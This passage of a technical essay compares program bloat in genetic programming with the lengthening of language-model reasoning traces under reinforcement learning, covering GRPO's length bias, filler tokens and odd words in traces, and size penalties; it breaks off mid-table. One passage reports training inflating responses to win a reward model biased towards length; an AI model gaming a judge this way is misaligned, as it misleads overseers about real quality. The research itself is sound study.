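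Langdon and Poli's argument transfers badly to reasoning traces, even though it works without crossover. It assumes a search without a length bias, and pretraining gives a language model a strong one. There are vastly more possible traces of 1,000 tokens than of 100, but the model doesn't sample evenly among them. If it has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, it will write 100 tokens on average, however many longer texts exist.

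### Crossover and tiny programs

In the toy run at the start, crossover turned parents of 7 and 5 nodes into children of 11 and 1. The total stayed at 12 because crossover only moves nodes between programs. It doesn't change the average size, but it can make the sizes much more unequal.

Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out where this leads if crossover acts alone. When every inner node has two branches, the share of trees with n inner nodes approaches

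P(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ,

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n + 1, and p is a constant that depends on the average size. With p = 0.4 the average tree has 29 nodes. Yet 12% of the trees are a single leaf, and a third have seven nodes or fewer.

Dignum, Poli and others proposed the crossover-bias theory of program growth in 2007. According to this theory, crossover produces tiny programs, some of them only a single leaf. Such programs hardly ever solve a real problem, so selection discards most of them, and the average size of the remaining programs rises. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, and the process repeats.

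Something similar could happen to traces at first. A model's responses to a question vary in length, and if the shortest ones usually fail, training will make them rarer and the average length will rise. But this growth should eventually stop, because a model that no longer gives one-line answers to hard questions is unlikely to start again, whereas crossover keeps producing tiny programs.

### The size evolution equation

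A single formula covers growth from any of these causes, provided that crossover leaves the average size alone. Suppose selection picks parents in proportion to fitness. A program with fitness f then gets f / f̄ times the average number of offspring, where f̄ is the population's average fitness. The expected average length in the next generation is each program's length ℓ weighted by that number:

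new average length = average of (ℓ × f) / f̄.

Subtracting the old average length, ℓ̄, gives

expected change = [average of (ℓ × f) − ℓ̄ × f̄] / f̄ = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄.

The covariance, Cov(ℓ, f), is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter. Here is the calculation for four programs:

| Length | Fitness | Length × fitness | Share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 25% |
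| 30 | 2 | 60 | 25% |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 37.5% |

The average length is 25 and the average fitness is 2. The third column averages 57.5, so the covariance is 57.5 − 25 × 2 = 7.5, and the expected change is 7.5 / 2 = 3.75 nodes. The same calculation works for tournament selection if you replace each program's fitness with the expected number of times it becomes a parent.

In *Parsimony pressure made easy*, Poli and McPhee (2014) show that this size evolution equation is directly related to the Price equation, and use it to set a size penalty that controls average length. If all programs are equally fit, the covariance between length and fitness is zero, and the programs should not grow systematically, however many introns they contain.

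Langdon's very long runs show that even a very small covariance can matter. In one run, all 500 trees had the maximum fitness by generation 312. After that, the average size both rose and fell, as we'd expect with almost no fitness differences to select on. But in about two thirds of generations, crossover still broke at least one tree, and 90% of the broken trees had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. Suppose one tree in 500 fails and is half the average size. Discarding it raises the average by only 0.1%, but if that happened every generation, the average would grow 2.7-fold in 1,000 generations.

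Langdon suggests that growth stops when trees become so large that crossover hits their working code less than about once per generation. This should happen at a size of roughly

population × effective length = 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes.

Langdon tested the idea with populations of 50, which should level off at around 25,000 nodes, and let ten runs continue for up to 100,000 generations. The largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, far above that limit. But by the end of each run, the average tree was at most 6% of that run's peak, and the median over all the runs was 42,507 nodes. This median is close enough to the predicted limit to make the idea plausible, especially as Langdon had to guess the effective length.

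Growth also depends on whether fitness is continuous or discrete. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000), Langdon followed populations for up to 600 generations. Program size eventually grew with the square of the number of generations on problems with continuous fitness, but growth slowed as populations converged on problems with discrete fitness. This fits the equation, because continuous scores nearly always leave some difference in fitness for selection to act on.

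### The same equation for traces

A similar formula applies to reasoning traces if we imagine a training step that changes the probability of each whole trace separately. Let p be a trace's probability, A its advantage and η a small step size. The new probability is

p′ = p × (1 + η × A).

The advantages average zero, so the probabilities still add up to 1. If L is the length of a trace, then

new average length = old average length + η × average of (L × A).

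Because A averages zero, the last average is just the covariance, so

change in average length = η × Cov(L, A).

Suppose a model writes four equally likely traces of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and only the two longer ones are right. Their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the covariance between length and advantage is 100. With η = 0.01, the average length rises by one token per step. If only the two shorter traces were right, it would fall by one token per step.

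Training with GRPO can lengthen a model's traces even if its wrong answers are longer on average than its right ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that wrong answers do tend to be longer. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. But hard questions produce both longer traces and more mistakes, and GRPO compares traces only with others for the same question. A model might write 500 tokens on easy questions and get them right, and write 5,000 on hard ones and usually get them wrong. If its best attempts at each hard question were the longest, its traces would grow.

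A real network can't adjust traces one at a time, because they all come from the same weights. If it learns to double-check its work on hard questions, it may also start double-checking easy ones, where it doesn't help. Some of the growth on easy questions could be a side effect of useful growth on hard ones. GP has no real equivalent of this side effect.

The network also controls length through the token that ends a response. Fatemi and colleagues show that GRPO's update tends to make this token less likely when the response has a negative advantage and more likely when the advantage is positive. Training on a wrong answer therefore pushes the model to keep writing at the point where it stopped, even if writing more wouldn't have helped.

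### How GRPO adds its own bias

The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. Liu and colleagues point out that this treats long and short responses differently:

| Response | Advantage | Length | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Long and wrong | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Short and right | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
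| Long and right | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |

Training penalizes each token of a wrong answer a tenth as much if the answer is ten times as long. It therefore favours longer responses among wrong answers and shorter responses among right ones.

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response has more tokens, so dividing by length doesn't by itself establish a bias. A thousand penalties of 0.001 add up to the same total as a hundred of 0.01. But each response has only one end marker, and that marker is penalized ten times as much when the model stops after 100 tokens as when it stops after 1,000. Liu and colleagues also derive the update that increases the expected reward, and it doesn't divide by length. So even if the totals match, GRPO gives long responses less weight than it should. Fatemi and colleagues agree about the direction of the bias but argue for it differently.

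Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with each version. In both runs, responses got longer as the rewards improved. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the improvement slowed, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter, and reasoning performance held up. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison can't show exactly how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

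The correction has a price, since *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it makes the updates noisier.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses during training, and researchers often attributed this to skills such as self-correction. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed. They also found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) that they checked, although the formula for this older training algorithm doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

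### Growth when every answer is wrong

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response got a reward of −0.5, whatever its length, but the responses still grew longer.

They explain this by how PPO passes the reward back from the end of a response. Ignoring errors in the model's predictions of its own reward, the last token gets the full reward R, the one before it gets λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on. With the usual setting of λ = 0.95, these shares add up to R / (1 − 0.95), or 20R, for any long response. Averaging over T tokens gives

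average loss ≈ −20R / T.

With R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so it favours longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when R is positive.

Fatemi and colleagues found that responses grew longer even when every response received the same reward. The covariance between length and reward was therefore zero, so the growth must have come from the algorithm or the way the network responded to it. This is much better evidence than their graph, in which the loss falls as the responses lengthen. They call the graph direct evidence that reducing the loss drives the growth, but it adds little because the formula guarantees this pattern whatever made the responses longer.

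GRPO gives every response to such a problem an advantage of zero, and the reward-based part of its loss also stayed at zero in Fatemi and colleagues' test.

### When the same division shortens responses

Dividing by length can also make responses shorter, as it does in a newer algorithm, GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization). GSPO measures how far the model has moved since it wrote a response, and ignores the whole response if the change is too large. GRPO applies the same kind of check to each token separately.

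Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same vision-language model with each algorithm, keeping everything else the same. Responses got longer with GRPO and much shorter with GSPO. They attribute the shortening to GSPO's usual settings, which discard more wrong responses than right ones. The right ones then dominate the update, and among those, dividing by length favours short responses.

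Their own algorithm, LUSPO, cancels the division by multiplying each response's contribution by its length. It produced longer responses and better scores on the AIME competition problems:

| Model | Algorithm | Average length in tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
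| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing a length bias shortened responses in one study and lengthened them in another. The biased algorithm was worse in both, because it wasted tokens in the first and cut off useful reasoning in the second.

GSPO also depends on length in another way, which *VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) both analyse. Suppose training has made each token of two responses about 1% more likely since the model wrote them. A response of 100 tokens is then about 2.7 times as likely as before, and one of 1,000 tokens about 22,000 times. GSPO averages the change over the tokens, so it gives both responses a weight of about 1.01, even though the long response's probability has changed far more. Both papers instead base the weight on the change in the whole response's probability.

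Response length also depends on the training questions. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO's responses collapsed in length when they trained on mixed science questions, but grew when they added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning. Even ordinary GRPO reduced responses almost to nothing in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), apparently because the model could earn its reward with very short answers.

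### When longer reasoning succeeds more often

Traces may also grow because the extra reasoning works. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (ICLR 2026), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues built a task where this is clearly the reason. The model receives a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. This is a form of the parity problem, which is extremely hard for networks to learn in one step but easy if they can multiply the numbers one at a time.

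Tsilivis and colleagues first trained small models on examples in which a fraction p of the solutions showed every intermediate product and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write both types in the same proportions. Their long solutions were right, but their short ones were guesses, and so right half the time. Overall accuracy was

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

They then rewarded correct solutions. In the simplest version, the model trains only on its own correct output. All the long solutions survive but only half the short ones do, so the share of long solutions becomes

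p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p / (1 + p).

The share of long solutions rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84% over four rounds, with the odds doubling each round.

The size evolution equation gives the same growth. With 50 numbers, a long solution has 50 tokens and a short one has 1, not counting the end marker. When p is 25%, the average length is 13.25 tokens. The covariance between length and success is about 4.59, and dividing it by the average success rate of 0.625 gives an increase of 7.35 tokens. This raises the average to 20.6 tokens, which is the average when 40% of solutions are long.

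If the model always picks its most likely next token, accuracy also jumps suddenly when p passes one third. All long solutions begin by copying the first number, and so do half of the short ones, by chance. Once the model has copied that number, the probability that it is writing a long solution is therefore 2p / (1 + p), the same expression as before. When p is above one third, this probability exceeds one half, so the model continues and gets the right answer instead of stopping there with a guess. In the experiments with 50 numbers and p = 25%, accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a few rounds of reinforcement learning, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

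The formula assumes that the model keeps writing long and short solutions in the proportions it trained on, and that it learns nothing from the short ones. Real training data are messier, and in this task the long solutions contained no filler. But Tsilivis and colleagues saw much the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained on school arithmetic problems, with written reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning then quickly made its responses longer and raised its accuracy to that of a model trained with reasoning in every example.

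### Telling bloat from useful growth

A positive covariance means that longer traces scored better, but it doesn't explain why. In the parity task the extra tokens did the calculation, but the covariance would also be positive if they had only raised the score from a judge biased towards long answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes such a case, with a learned reward model as the judge. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO doubled its average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that discouraged length raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, and its gains were at least comparable to GRPO's. Nearly all of GRPO's extra length was therefore bloat, even though the reward model had scored it favourably.

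Growth that comes from the algorithm should be easier to identify. Researchers could train a copy of the model with random rewards, so that longer traces have no systematic advantage. If its responses consistently lengthen, the algorithm or the network is responsible, and the amount of growth is a rough estimate of how much to subtract from the growth in an ordinary run. Researchers could also change only how the algorithm handles length, then check whether accuracy suffers.

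It is better to compare several models that differ mainly in how much they write than to check only that accuracy and length rose together. In some runs, Tsilivis and colleagues began reinforcement learning before the model had properly learned the long solutions, and its responses could then grow longer without the model learning the task.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared copies of three small models trained with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best copy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the copy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The training algorithm weighted every token in a group equally, so GRPO's division by response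 length can't explain the extra length. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the copy trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalized copy, or slightly better.

The second half of those 12,000-token responses looks like bloat by the usual definition, but length still helped by another measure. Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. Longer reasoning made it right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall, but also scattered more of the individual attempts among wrong answers.

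Suppose a model that writes short traces solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 30%. On the second problem, half of its attempts give the same wrong answer. With longer traces, it solves the two problems in 60% and 50% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are spread across many different values. The average accuracy of a single attempt falls from 60% to 55%, but the most common answer across many attempts is now correct on both problems instead of only the first. Whether the extra tokens are bloat therefore depends on whether the user samples one answer or takes the most common of many.

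## Odd content that does useful work

An intron does not affect a program's output, but it may still affect how well evolution finds better programs. Odd text in a reasoning trace could help more directly, because a language model does some computation at every token, whatever the token is.

### Do introns help the search?

Koza reported in 1992 that pruning introns in every generation made GP perform significantly worse, according to *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1996) deliberately put introns into programs and found that this could improve fitness, performance on new inputs and running time. But in *A Study in Program Response and the Negative Effects of Introns*, Andre and Teller (1996) found that adding introns, or even making them easier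 to evolve, could seriously degrade the search. In *Semantic Search-Based Genetic Programming and the Effect of Intron Deletion*, Castelli, Vanneschi and Silva (2014) used a system that produced large programs full of introns, deleted the introns during evolution and saw no effect on performance.

These results can all be right if the value of introns depends on how the search works. Where crossover does a lot of damage, introns can protect working code. In Cartesian GP, which usually relies on mutation alone, they can help in a different way. A Cartesian program is a numbered list of nodes, each of which takes its inputs from the program's inputs or from earlier nodes, and one entry states which node supplies the output. Any node that doesn't feed into the output is inactive. Suppose the target is again x² + x + 1:

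| Step | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Output taken from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x × x | node 1 + 1 | node 1 + x | node 2 | x² + 1 |
| First mutation | x × x | node 1 + 1 | node 2 + x | node 2 | x² + 1 |
| Second mutation | x × x | node 1 + 1 | node 2 + x | node 3 | x² + x + 1 |

The first mutation alters an inactive node, so fitness stays the same. Cartesian GP lets a child replace its parent if it is at least as fit, so the change survives, and the second mutation then produces the perfect program. The search could use the inactive node to build the answer without breaking a program that partly worked. Miller and Smith (2006), in *Redundancy and computational efficiency in Cartesian genetic programming*, report that such "junk" is very beneficial to the search.

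### A search without introns

Ratle and Sebag built stochastic grammar-based GP partly to test whether introns are useful in themselves. If they are, a system that doesn't use crossover should either evolve introns anyway or perform worse without them.

The system builds programs from grammar rules, such as "an expression can be a variable" or "an expression can be an operation on two expressions". Each rule has a weight, initially 1, that determines how often the system chooses it. In every generation the system samples 500 programs. For each of the two best, it raises the weight of every rule the program used by 0.1%, and for each of the two worst, it lowers the weights by about as much. A rule used by both of the best programs and neither of the worst for 1,000 generations would reach a weight of about 7.4. Small random changes to the weights keep the search from settling too early.

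Ratle and Sebag asked the system to rediscover a law from materials science. When a constant force F pulls on a spring and a damper mounted side by side, the displacement after time t is

u(t) = (F/K) × (1 − e^(−Kt/C)),

where K is the stiffness of the spring and C describes the damper. The better version of the system, which kept separate weights for each level of the program tree, found the law in 5 of 20 runs. Ordinary GP never found it with the same budget of two million evaluations. Its programs shrank at first and then grew exponentially, while those of the new system stayed almost the same size and showed no growth of introns.

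So a search can succeed without accumulating introns, at least on this problem. But the comparison can't show that avoiding them helped, because the new system also had a grammar that ordinary GP lacked. The grammar allowed only formulas with consistent physical units, which rules out adding seconds to metres. Ratle and Sebag report that their system also beat a version of GP with a grammar, but they don't give the figures.

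### Cells with no connection to the output

It can be hard to tell whether a part is useless, because it may affect the rest by a route nobody has considered. The classic example is the circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). Thompson evolved it on a block of 100 cells in a chip that software can rewire, using 1,800 bits to describe each wiring plan. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It had no clock, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly.

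Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip for five seconds. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. He then looked for cells that did nothing. He traced the wires back from the output and found that about half the cells had no wired connection to it. Next, a program picked cells at random and fixed each one's output at a constant value, keeping the change only if the circuit still worked. Nikankin and colleagues removed sentences from traces one after another in much the same way.

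Only 32 cells had to stay active, but some of these had no wired path to the output. Holding the output of one such cell constant severely impaired the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Other cells had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but holding all of them constant made a noticeable difference. Thompson had to check these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes.

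The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%, though another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

In an ordinary GP program, (x − x) can affect the output only through the operations in the tree. A language model also has a hidden route, because each token it reads or writes leaves internal activations that the model can use when it processes later tokens. A word with no relevant meaning can therefore still carry information to the answer. In this respect a reasoning trace is more like Thompson's chip than like a GP program.

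### How dots can add computation

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a token can use the previous layer's results for earlier tokens. Putting ten dots between the question and the answer gives a four-layer model 40 more layer computations, and the model can use each dot to work on a different part of the problem. But no sequence of dependent steps can be longer than four layers, because a dot doesn't return the last layer's result to the first.

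If the model writes "60" after working it out, the next token starts from that result in the first layer. With ten written words, a calculation can run through as many as 44 layers in sequence. Meaningful text can therefore give a model more sequential steps, in addition to the extra parallel work that filler provides.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this on the 3SUM problem. The model receives a list of multi-digit items and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. The model can use one dot to add a pair of items and check whether a third item completes it. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

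Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer model from scratch. On lists of 12 items, it scored 100% with dots. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after training for five times as long. To check that the model was using the dots, they took one trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer. It reached 98% with 60% of the dots. That makes sense, since 14 items form 91 pairs, about half the original number of dots.

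An easier task was to count the pairs that add up to zero among items disguised by a simple code. Accuracy was 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written reasoning and 78.7% with neither.

The models needed worked examples to learn to use the dots. Half of their training examples showed the pairwise sums written out, in a form the models could compute in parallel over the dots. When all the examples had only dots, accuracy on the longer lists stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. In eight of nine runs, examples in which each written step depended on earlier results didn't help either. Human reasoning usually has that step-by-step form, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler. Pfau and colleagues thought that later models might benefit from it if ordinary text contained enough examples of parallel reasoning.

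### Newer models gain without special training

Later models did start to benefit from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a row of numbers before the answer. Counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots, "lorem ipsum" dummy text and stating the problem five times worked about as well. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model to gain measurably from filler or repetition.

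The effect varied widely between models. These are the scores on generated arithmetic problems, again without written reasoning:

| Model | Question only | Counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

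The small gains for GPT-5.2 from counting and for DeepSeek V3 from either method could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro gained from repetition but lost a lot of accuracy when it had to read the numbers, so extra tokens can also hurt performance.

Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 still scored about 51% on the competition problems when the prompt called the numbers distractors, which suggests that the higher score didn't come only from the prompt making the model try harder. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) give stronger evidence in *Reading Between the Dots*, which examines the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler helped only when it came after the question, as we'd expect if the models use it to work on the question.

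In one task, Brauer and colleagues asked the model to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). They translated the activations at each dot into the most similar word or number. The first fact tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing.

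To check that the model was using this information, they copied the activations from one question's dots into another's. Suppose the model has to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, which gives 128. The copied activations come from a question that adds 93 to the atomic number of tungsten, which gives 167. In pairs like this, with 100 dots, copying raised the other question's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore held information specific to the question, though the model also relied on other sources.

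Models can also write useful filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. Filler that helps this much could spread through training because it improves accuracy, without hitchhiking. If a tenth of a model's responses contained the counting tokens, one round of training on only its correct responses would raise that share to about 15%.

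But these models had to answer without reasoning in words. A model that can write "60 + 42" can use the same tokens better, and a trace of several thousand tokens already has plenty of room for parallel work. The benefit also levels off. Opus 4.5 scored 51.0% after counting to 300 and 50.2% after counting to 3,000. A few extra repetitions of "disclaim" in a long trace would probably add very little computation. Filler is more likely to matter when the trace contains almost nothing else, as when GPT-6 Astra described sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly. Testing Astra on the same questions with no trace would show whether the description helped.

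### Training on wrong or irrelevant traces

A model can also give correct answers when its trace is wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University. The researchers replaced the correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote an invalid trace before giving the right answer.

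Kambhampati compares writing a trace to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. On his account, the extra tokens help the model retrieve a suitable answer from what it learned in training. The dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiment suggest that the tokens may instead have provided room for computation. Or the model may have learned to ignore the traces and solve the problems directly. Training a third model on the same problems without traces would test this. If it did just as well, the traces probably contributed nothing.

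The experiment shows that a model can learn a task without correct reasoning to imitate, but not that ordinary reasoning models ignore what they write. Those models have learned from a large body of text in which earlier statements usually matter to later ones. In direct tests, such as Arditi and colleagues' experiment with loan applications, the content of their reasoning often affects their answers. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that findings from small open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

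A meaningless trace also can't replace a long chain of dependent steps. If each calculation depends on the one before and the chain is too long for the model's layers, the model has to write some results down. Training on corrupted traces is therefore most likely to be harmless on problems that the model can solve in a few steps or by recognising a familiar pattern.

### Nonsense as a way out of a rut

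1a3orn suggests another use for odd text, which he calls context refresh. A person who is stuck can go for a walk, but a model has to keep writing, and what it has just written strongly influences what it writes next. If it has kept repeating a failed approach, a few hundred tokens of nonsense might weaken that influence enough for it to try something new. Training would then reward the nonsense because attempts that include it succeed more often.

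o3's loop of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", which ended with a decision to step back, fits this description, but one excerpt can't show that the loop helped o3 to step back. There is also a simpler way to change direction, since a model can write "let me try another approach", and nobody has shown that nonsense works better. Distance may not help much in any case, because a transformer can still draw on text from thousands of tokens earlier.

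1a3orn predicts that models with tools should write less nonsense, because running a program or opening a file also interrupts a repetitive train of thought. Meta's experience with Code World Model seems to count against this, since gibberish increased most in software engineering tasks, where the model used tools. But those attempts were also very long, which gave the model more chances to get stuck.

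A refresh could be useful and still be hard to detect. Suppose one trace in ten gets stuck, and nonsense raises a stuck trace's chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. Removing all the nonsense would lower overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and researchers might conclude that the nonsense did nothing. They would have to look at the stuck traces separately to see its effect.

Adele Lopez, a commenter on 1a3orn's post, sometimes chants "math math math" to herself to get into the right frame of mind, and thinks certain words may do the same for a model. If so, the choice of word would matter, whereas almost any interruption should work as a refresh.

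### Separating useful filler from accidents

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers remove the odd words or replace them with neutral text of the same length.

| What the odd words do | If researchers remove them | If neutral text replaces them | Where they should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a spandrel) | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Nowhere |
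| Provide room for parallel work | Some loss, mainly in short traces | Little or no loss | Problems that split into independent parts |
| Refresh the context | Fewer recoveries from repetition | Little or no loss if the text is long enough | Traces that have got stuck |
| Put the model into a useful mode | Some loss | Some loss | Wherever that mode suits the task |
| Carry meaning in a new language | A large loss | A large loss | Steps that depend on what the words mean |

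Word counts are another clue about the last row. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, in a regular pattern called the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. 1a3orn expects a new language to follow this pattern, while spandrels and refreshes need not.

A fair experiment would stop traces just before the odd words and let the model continue many times under each condition. Any edit can confuse the model, so researchers should also replace ordinary passages of the same length and count only the additional loss from replacing the odd ones. They should also choose the neutral text carefully, because a poor substitute could make meaningless words look meaningful. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, counting in order helped more than the same numbers in scrambled order.

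In open models, researchers could also look for intermediate results in the activations at the odd words. Brauer and colleagues had another language model interpret the words and numbers decoded from filler, and recovered hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases. Their tasks had simple, known intermediate steps, however. Finding a value at "marinade" wouldn't prove that the model uses it there, since the same value may be available at many other tokens. Copying the activations from one trace into another, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots, would better test whether it does.

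## Penalising size in genetic programming

GP users had to keep their programs small long before anyone agreed on why programs grow, so most of their methods act directly on size. Some cap program size, and others make large programs less likely to become parents. Size-fair crossover changes how the algorithm builds children, without penalising size. All of these methods face the same difficulty, because solving a problem sometimes takes bigger programs and size alone doesn't show whether the extra code is useful.

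### Limits on size and depth

Koza used a hard limit on size or depth. When a child exceeds the limit, the system replaces it with a copy of one of its parents. *GP Theory and its Applications*, a chapter of the *Field Guide*, points out that parents near the limit have oversized children most often, so they are copied most often, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero avoids this problem, as does repeating the crossover with new cut points or new parents. Depth limits also produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while size limits produce stringy ones.

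The chapter's rule of thumb is to set the size limit 50% to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest possible solution. For x² + x + 1, which takes 7 nodes, that means a limit of 11 to 21 nodes. On a real problem nobody knows the smallest size in advance, and a limit below it rules out every solution.

A size limit can do harm even when it leaves room for a solution. Nordin and Banzhaf found that a tight limit sometimes made their system converge faster, but often kept it from reaching an optimal solution. Once programs reach the limit, they can't grow by adding padding, so crossover will hit their working code less often only if they have less of it. Selection then favours simpler programs, even some that do the task less well.

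A depth limit, by contrast, may hardly restrain size. Under a common limit of 17 layers, a binary tree can have 131,071 nodes. Langdon found in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* that standard crossover made trees deeper by roughly one layer per generation, so a typical run of 50 generations would still hit the limit well before it ended.

Cartesian GP has a built-in size limit, because every program has the same number of nodes. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* notes that this helps to control bloat. A fixed size doesn't remove introns, since inactive nodes can take up much of the space.

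### A constant penalty

The linear penalty subtracts c × ℓ from a program's fitness, so its effect depends on the constant c. Programs still bloat if c is too small, but if it is too large, selection depends almost entirely on size and the population collapses to tiny, useless programs. In the toy run, the wrong but shorter x + 2 beat the perfect child at c = 1, and the single constant 2 would beat both at c = 3.

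A good value of c for one problem may be a bad one for another, because c sets how much fitness a program loses for each node. Suppose fitness is the number of test cases a program gets right, and c = 0.1. A change that solves one more case then raises the penalised score only if it adds fewer than 10 nodes. If the next improvement takes 15 nodes, selection will reject it every time it appears. Nordin and Banzhaf therefore recommend scaling the fitness function so that its smallest step balances the biggest change in size.

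Nordin and Banzhaf added a moderate constant penalty to the polynomial task described earlier. After some generations, the absolute and effective lengths were the same, so the introns had gone, but the system didn't converge to an optimal solution. They think the penalty was too strong, and expect that a weaker one would have stopped the exponential growth and kept the two lengths close together.

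Their formula for effective fitness helps to explain the failure. With a penalty of P per instruction it becomes

f_e = f (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a) − P × C_a.

Padding still protects working code from crossover, but each extra instruction now costs P. Setting the derivative with respect to C_a to zero gives the total length at which effective fitness is highest:

C_a = √(p_c × p_d × f × C_e / P).

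The table compares two programs, using p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8 as before.

| Penalty per instruction | Program | Best total length | Effective fitness |
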